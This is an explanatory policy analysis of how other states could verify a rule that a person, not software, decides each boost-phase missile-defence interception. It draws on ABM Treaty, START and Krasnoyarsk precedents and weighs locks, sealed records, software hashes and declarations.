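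The largest recent test was the war of June 2025, when Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days. Israeli officials said their defences stopped about 86% of the missiles they tried to intercept, and about 30 people died in Israel. If the 14% that got through caused nearly all of these deaths, the same missiles might have killed about 200 people had there been no defence, so interception saved perhaps 180 lives. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on how many people were in shelters and where the intercepted missiles would have landed.

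Interception also killed people. After Iran's missile attack of October 2024, part of a missile fell on a Palestinian man near Jericho and killed him. A boost-phase hit on a missile with a nuclear warhead would create the same kind of danger on a larger scale.

These wars are good evidence for automated tracking and target assignment, but weaker evidence against a phase limit, because a limit that ended with the post-boost phase would not have applied to most of these shots. A 300-second limit that covered short-range missiles might have led to deaths in 2003. Israel's Iron Dome also has an easier task than a defence against ICBMs. *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* reports claims that Iron Dome disables 80% to 90% of its short-range targets, and argues that neither this nor the defence of Israel against Iranian missiles is evidence that Golden Dome will succeed. A defence that lets through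 one missile in seven saves many lives when the warheads are conventional, but against ten nuclear warheads it would on average let one or two reach their targets.

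## How compliance could be verified

A phase limit applies to a choice made inside a computer. Other governments can count a defence's interceptors from outside, because radars and telescopes track satellites and infrared sensors detect an interceptor's engine when it fires. These instruments cannot show whether an officer or a program picked the target, and engineers can change the program in minutes.

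Congress could check compliance with an American rule such as Section 224 fairly easily, since it can send auditors with security clearances to read the code and question the crews. Compliance with an international limit would be harder to verify, because the country operating the defence would have to convince a foreign government it might one day fight.

A state could gain a lot by cheating. Suppose it agrees that a person will take 30 seconds over each boost-phase decision, and builds enough interceptors to stop ten missiles under that rule. By the American Physical Society's figures, it needs 5,500 interceptors against the slow-burning Hwasong-15. If it secretly switches to automatic fire, the same 5,500 can stop about 14 missiles. Against the fast-burning Hwasong-18, it needs 36,000 interceptors, and the switch raises the number of missiles they can stop from ten to about 22. The switch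 would add no new hardware. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that full autonomy on some drones may be only a setting on a remotely operated weapon. Patriot's automatic mode is also a setting.

### What the ABM Treaty limited

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited two rivals' missile defences without inspections. It let each side keep two defended areas, each with a radius of 150 km and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Article V of the treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

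The same article banned "automatic or semi-automatic" systems for reloading launchers quickly. "Automatic" here refers to loading machinery, and the treaty did not require a person to decide to fire. The ban kept the launcher count meaningful, because 100 launchers that reload in minutes are equivalent to several hundred that do not.

Each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, its own satellites and other sensors. Article XII forbade both sides to interfere with these or deliberately hide things from them. The negotiators limited battle management by restricting the large radars that tracked warheads and guided interceptors, the one part of it that satellites could photograph. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to manage a defence of the interior.

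This approach would catch less today, because Golden Dome's tracking would come largely from satellites that also have innocent uses, and its assignment software could run on ordinary computers.

The treaty also banned tests "in an ABM mode", to stop each side from secretly giving air defence weapons the ability to hit long-range missiles, but it did not define the phrase. The Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that the treaty set up to settle such questions, defined it in terms of events in its *Agreed Statement*. An interceptor was tested in an ABM mode if an ABM radar had guided it to intercept a long-range missile, or a target flying like one, whether or not it hit. A radar was tested in an ABM mode if it had tracked such a target and guided an interceptor toward it. Satellites and radars could observe much of this, and both sides knew where to look because the commission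 named each country's test ranges.

A phase limit could copy the idea and forbid tests "in an automatic mode". However, observers could tell an ABM test from an air defence test because the target was faster and flew higher, whereas a boost-phase test looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program gives the order. The commission also postponed the question of interceptors that need no ABM radar to guide them, a category that includes interceptors in orbit.

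In 1997 the United States and four former Soviet states tried to draw a clearer line between ABM systems and theatre defences. According to the official summaries in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997), their agreements barred testing theatre defences against targets with a speed above 5 km a second or a range above 3,500 km. The states also agreed to ban theatre interceptors in space, because distinguishing them from ABM interceptors was "difficult if not impossible", to exchange data, and to give ten days' notice of certain tests. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

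### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory.

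Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, later published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The Soviets let American visitors tour the site in 1987. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty and that Moscow would dismantle it (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)).

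The case supports limits on things that are large and slow to build. The United States found the radar before it worked, and the Soviets never finished it. But Moscow took more than six years to admit the violation, even though the radar was ten storeys high. A government accused of breaking a limit on software could deny everything, and its rival would have no photograph to show. The slow dispute was also tolerable in the 1980s because building a national defence around the radar would have taken years, whereas a switch to automatic fire takes effect at once.

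### What START adds

START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, let each side look much more closely at the other's weapons. It required both sides to exchange recordings of telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a flight test, and banned encryption of these signals, with limited exceptions. It also put permanent monitors at the gates of missile plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). A State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START* states that the exchange covered every test flight and included the missiles' acceleration profiles.

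Telemetry helped because START based a missile's warhead count on its flight tests. Under the treaty text that Equipo Nizkor reproduces, a new type of missile counted as carrying at least the largest number of warheads with which it had flown. A state that wanted to rely on a missile carrying ten warheads had to test it with ten, and the telemetry would show the other side that it had done so.

A missile defence treaty could require each interceptor's telemetry to include the times at which it received its target and the order to fire. It could also count every interceptor of a type as automatic once any of them had fired automatically in a test. However, an automatic mode may differ from a manual one by a single step, which developers can test in a simulator, and they can test everything else in flights with an officer in charge.

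START inspectors also counted and measured weapons at their bases, and each side exhibited its types of missile so that the other's inspectors could recognise them later. A software exhibition could show each declared mode on a working console, but it would not prove that the same program ran on ordinary days. Inspectors have solved a similar problem with hardware. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 and not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show, from outside a sealed computer, whether its software has an automatic mode.

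### Watching tests and command centres

Foreign observers at a flight test could stand behind the crew and note when the software proposed an interceptor, when an officer approved it and when it fired. They could also tell the officer to refuse at a moment they choose and check that nothing fired. This would show that the defence can work with a person in the loop, and roughly how long the person takes, but not that it always works that way, because a cheating state would run the test in manual mode.

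Observers would also learn how fast the interceptors fly and how quickly the sensors find a target. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes letting Russia measure the top speed of two types of American Aegis interceptor from a ship near the test site in Hawaii, and argues that the figures would not help Russia defeat the defence. A crew's usual decision time is more sensitive, because an attacker could plan around it.

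Inspectors at a command centre could examine consoles, duty rosters, training records and written procedures. They might find that a rule was impossible to follow. For example, if an officer needs seven seconds to approve each shot, three officers can approve about 25 shots a minute, so they could not individually approve a hundred in a minute.

Inspecting the software itself would provide much weaker evidence. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a state could update its programs as soon as inspectors left, far more easily than it could build extra missiles. It could also fight from an undeclared second command centre.

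The visit would expose almost everything an attacker wants to know, including gaps in sensor coverage and the value the software assigns to each city. Nuclear inspectors have ways to check compliance without seeing such secrets. For example, in the inspections of empty warhead stores that Acton and colleagues propose, the host may cover sensitive objects, and inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that no warhead is underneath. Inspectors could not take a similar measurement to check the software on a covered computer.

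### Locks in the firing circuit

A physical lock is harder to undo than a software restriction. American nuclear missile launches already require two officers to turn keys. A missile defence could have a similar lock that keeps the firing signal from reaching an interceptor until two people have used their keys. The closest published proposal is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), where the operator and the commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon does not work without the codes.

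Because the officers would be on the ground, each interceptor in orbit would need a chip that starts the engine only after it receives valid codes from both keys. Nobody can inspect the chips after launch, so inspectors would have to examine them at the factory or the launch site, much as START monitors watched the gates at Votkinsk.

Inspectors could open a random sample of interceptors instead of every one. If one in ten had a hidden bypass, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one. If only one in 100 had a bypass, the chance would fall to 18%, but so few automatic interceptors would add little to the defence.

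The lock proves that the codes arrived, but not that two people decided. Officers could approve a week's codes on Monday and leave the computer to use them, which would amount to a standing order. A chip that rejected codes more than a minute old would prevent this, but someone could still connect both keys to a machine that automatically approved every request from the software.

An enemy who understood the lock's design might find a way to keep every interceptor switched off, so each side would fear that the other's inspectors were looking for a way to do this. A lock would also leave the defence fully exposed to jamming.

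### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, so they propose checking afterwards that a human was in control. The control station would record the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the identity codes. A device called a "glass box", because both sides know how it works, would then compute a hash of the record, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one bit of the record would give a different hash, and nobody could work out the contents from the hash.

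The state keeps the record, and inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect time-stamped hashes of it. If someone later accuses the state of automatic fire, it hands over the record. The organisation recalculates the hash, and if it doesn't match the one collected earlier, the record has changed. A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fired, which must be after the order was given at the console.

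Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects states to release records some months after an event, and probably not much more than a year. Inspectors would choose events at random or ask about suspicious ones. A weapon that destroys itself would have to send its data to the control station before the attack. An interceptor in orbit could do that just before it left its satellite.

Other states can detect many interceptor launches with their own infrared sensors, which gives missile defence an advantage over drone warfare in verification. They could compare the launches they detect with the entries in the log, and a launch without an entry would be evidence of a violation.

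The scheme could still record a fake decision if an officer pressed a key connected to nothing and the program sent the real order a moment later. To prevent this, the filmed key would have to be the one that unlocks the firing circuit, so the log works best together with a lock.

Releasing the records would reveal sensitive information, which the hashes do not. A drone's video usually loses its military value within months, but a record of a rising missile shows what the defence's satellites can detect, and those satellites may stay in service for years. The state could hash the record in separate pieces and release only some, but it might then withhold the sensor picture, which investigators need to judge whether the officer had good reason to fire.

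Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine assessment or machine-processed data. A boost-phase crew could hardly meet this standard, because nearly everything on its screens has been processed by a machine. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences that must react faster than people can, such as those protecting inhabited places from incoming missiles, but only under human supervision and only when waiting for a human decision is unsafe.

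Sealed records would be most useful after a mistaken shot in peacetime, for example at a satellite launcher. They could help show whether a person had approved the shot, what that person had seen and how long the decision had taken. During a nuclear war they would come too late to be useful.

### Commitments to software versions

A state could also give the treaty organisation a hash of each version of its software before installing it. Inspectors could later compute the hash of the program on a command centre's computer and compare the two hashes. A match would show that the installed program is the declared one, without revealing any of the code.

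A matching hash does not show what the program does, so inspectors could run the declared version in a secure room in the host country and feed it simulated attacks, including some in which the operator refuses to fire. They could then compare hashes to check that the program on duty is the one that passed the test.

A state could evade a software hash check in several ways. It could control the interceptors from a second, undeclared computer, or include an automatic mode in the declared program that only a secret signal unlocks. The inspected computer could also report the declared program's hash while running different code, so inspectors would need a separate device to read its memory.

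The setting for manual or automatic fire may be in a small file outside the main program, so the state would have to commit to that file too. If the file could contain only the word "manual" or "automatic", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched the state's commitment. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Firing thresholds may also change daily, and engineers might need to correct the program within hours during a war, so the treaty would need rules for urgent updates that let inspectors tell a repair from a violation.

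### Declarations and confidence-building measures

The simplest method is for each state to declare which operating modes its missile defence has, who may switch them on and under what conditions. Other states could inspect only the document, and a government could lie in it, but leaks, budget papers or intercepted messages could expose the lie. Kallenborn notes that an autonomous weapon must also fit into a military's doctrine and training, which can leave further evidence.

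Publishing the exact thresholds for automatic fire would help an attacker stay just below them or trigger automatic fire on purpose. A declaration could avoid this by naming the modes and the rank of the officer who controls them but leaving out the thresholds. As a precedent, each state issued a non-binding statement of its plans for the faster theatre defences alongside the 1997 agreements and promised to update it every year.

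Declarations are a type of confidence-building measure, which aims to reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples, including hotlines, shared reports of incidents and invitations to watch military exercises. Such measures are often voluntary, and states can start small and change them easily. Acton and colleagues propose that China, Russia and the United States agree to announce missile launches, space launches and missile defence tests in advance. This would directly help a boost-phase crew. A hotline would help less, since two governments could hardly clear up a misunderstanding before the rocket burned out.

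### What response times reveal

If machines react much faster than people, an outside observer might recognise automatic fire by its speed. Altmann lists a reaction that seems too rapid as a reason to investigate, and Kallenborn thinks suitable sensors might detect it. For a boost-phase defence, an observer would measure the time between a missile's launch and the firing of an interceptor.

The interval between the missile's launch and the interceptor's includes the time the defence needed to detect and track the missile, which the observer does not know. If the interceptor leaves 60 seconds after the missile, tracking may have taken 30 seconds and an officer's decision another 30, or tracking may have taken 58 seconds and a computer's decision two. The crew could also have begun to decide during tracking, so even a very short interval does not prove that nobody approved the shot.

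People can also respond quickly, and an officer who is expecting an attack may press a key within three seconds of an alarm. The timing of a salvo gives slightly better evidence. If ten interceptors launch at ten missiles within two seconds, and each approval takes seven seconds, one officer cannot have approved them separately. But one officer could have approved the whole plan, or ten officers could have worked in parallel.

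An interceptor's sudden change of target would be stronger evidence of automated assignment. If a missile broke up by itself and the interceptor heading for it turned toward another, a person would be very unlikely to have made that choice within a second. Such a fast turn would suggest that software can reassign interceptors in flight, which a strict phase limit would forbid during boost.

Software could also imitate a crew's timing in tests if engineers programmed it to wait for a random period of 10 to 40 seconds. The delay does no harm in a test, but in a battle it would shorten the interceptor's flight as much as a real decision of the same length. A state that kept the delay in battle would lose most of what it had gained by cheating, though its defence would still work if the enemy jammed the link to the ground. Removing the delay might reveal the cheating, but only once the shooting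 had started.

The timing of an engagement is a reason to ask for its sealed record, but it is a poor basis for an accusation, because a well-trained crew that obeyed the rule might act fast enough to look automatic.

### Limits that others can check from outside

States have often regulated something they could observe instead of the thing that worried them. Scharre and Lamberth suggest doing the same for military AI by limiting a weapon's physical features, its visible behaviour or its computing power. Limits on computing power would not work for target assignment, since a laptop can assign thousands of interceptors in seconds.

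The most thorough substitute is a ban on space-based missile defences. Acton and colleagues propose an extendable 15-year ban between China, Russia and the United States. A working system would need realistic tests from orbit and hundreds of satellites, and both are hard to hide. Early-warning satellites would detect the launch of a test target and, if the interceptor hit it, would see the target's exhaust plume go out early. Radio signals from the test would be evidence even if nobody else could decode them.

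Acton and colleagues acknowledge that a state could test its interceptors against satellites, and that a midcourse defence with a few dozen satellites might look like a set of anti-satellite weapons. They also argued in 2021 that the United States would give up little under the ban, because it was unlikely ever to field a useful system. That argument is weaker now that Golden Dome has money, contracts and a schedule of flight tests. The ban would also remove interceptors that wait for a person's order, while ships and drones could still fire automatically.

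A cap on interceptors would give up less. By the American Physical Society's estimates, 600 interceptors would be enough to keep one within reach of a single Hwasong-15 even if the decision to fire took 30 seconds, but could do almost nothing against a large Russian or Chinese salvo. The cap would allow automatic fire but limit how much it could weaken another state's ability to retaliate. To verify the cap, inspectors would need to know how many interceptors each satellite carried. A rule adapted from START could provide that count by treating every satellite as carrying the largest number that any satellite of its type had released in a test.

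A limit on orbits could protect some countries more than others. A satellite's latitude never exceeds the tilt of its orbit from the equator. North Korea lies between about 38 and 43 degrees north, so an orbit tilted 45 degrees covers it well. Russia's ICBM bases lie north of about 51 degrees, more than 650 km beyond the edge of that orbit. In the illustrative time budget, an interceptor can fly only 540 km before a missile burns out, so one in that orbit could not reach a missile above those bases in time. China's large new silo fields, however, lie between about 40 and 42 degrees north, so the same orbit would cover them too.

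A 45-degree limit would reassure Moscow much more than Beijing. Telescopes and radars could easily check compliance. Tilting an orbit by another ten degrees requires a speed change of about 1.3 km a second, about a third of the total available to a 4 km-a-second interceptor. Under the limit, the United States would give up boost-phase defence against an accidental launch from a Russian base.

A fourth substitute is a minimum delay, such as a rule that no interceptor may be fired at a rocket until 75 seconds after the rocket's launch. In the illustrative case, tracking takes 45 seconds, so the crew would have 30 seconds to decide. Other states could check the delay with their own satellites, and nobody would have to prove who had made the decision. The defence would need about 1.7 times as many interceptors as one that fired as soon as it had tracked the rocket, the same increase as for a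 real 30-second decision. Automatic fire would then not extend the defence's reach, which removes much of the reason to cheat. However, the rule would not ensure that a person used the 30 seconds to decide, and a state could drop the delay as soon as a war began.

### Which methods could work now

Specialists disagree about whether compliance with rules on military AI can be verified at all. Altmann quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded in 2021 that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". He agrees that inspectors cannot confirm in advance that a weapon is unable to attack by itself, but argues that they can check afterwards whether a person controlled it. Both positions can be right, but the difference between checking before and after an attack matters for missile defence, because the attack that a treaty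 is supposed to prevent may leave nobody to inspect the records.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, because AI does not yet have an equivalent to the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on and trained experts can repeat. They see confidence-building measures as more practical for now. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, reached a similar view. It found that verification of intangible technology usually resembles risk assessment and spot checks more than a complete count.

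Research on treaties about AI development gives more reason for hope but applies only partly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks states could verify rules on training large models, given enough preparation, because training needs thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could find and count. Assignment software does not need such chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also deals with general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible treaty subject.

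The ranking below puts first the methods that states could adopt soonest.

| Rank | Method | What exists already | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declarations of operating modes | Published policies such as the Pentagon's directive | Other states must take the government's word |
| 2 | Response times | Early-warning satellites, best developed in the United States | They expose only careless cheating |
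| 3 | Observed tests | Proposals and agreed rules for invited observers | They show only the mode on display |
| 4 | Commitments to software versions | Hashing, which is routine | Proving which program is in control |
| 5 | Sealed records of engagements | All the main components | No trials with interceptors, and lasting sensor secrets |
| 6 | Two-person locks under foreign inspection | National locks on nuclear weapons | Fear of sabotage |
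| 7 | Inspection of command centres | Long experience of inspecting missile bases | Secrecy, and updates after the visit |

The ranking does not follow the strength of the evidence. Declarations come first although they constrain a cheat least. Locks would constrain a cheat more than any measure ranked above them, because a software update cannot remove them, but they come sixth. A cap on interceptors would be easier to verify than any rule about software, and the United States could probably count satellites reliably today. Russia and China have weaker sensors for watching space, though Acton and colleagues expect those sensors to improve.

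Baker's history of nuclear verification gives some reason to start with the weak methods. The strongest systems, which have had no known major failures, all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. But some early systems missed serious violations, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A government that began with declarations and observed tests would learn how its rivals behave, but could not rely on these methods enough to safely reduce its own forces.
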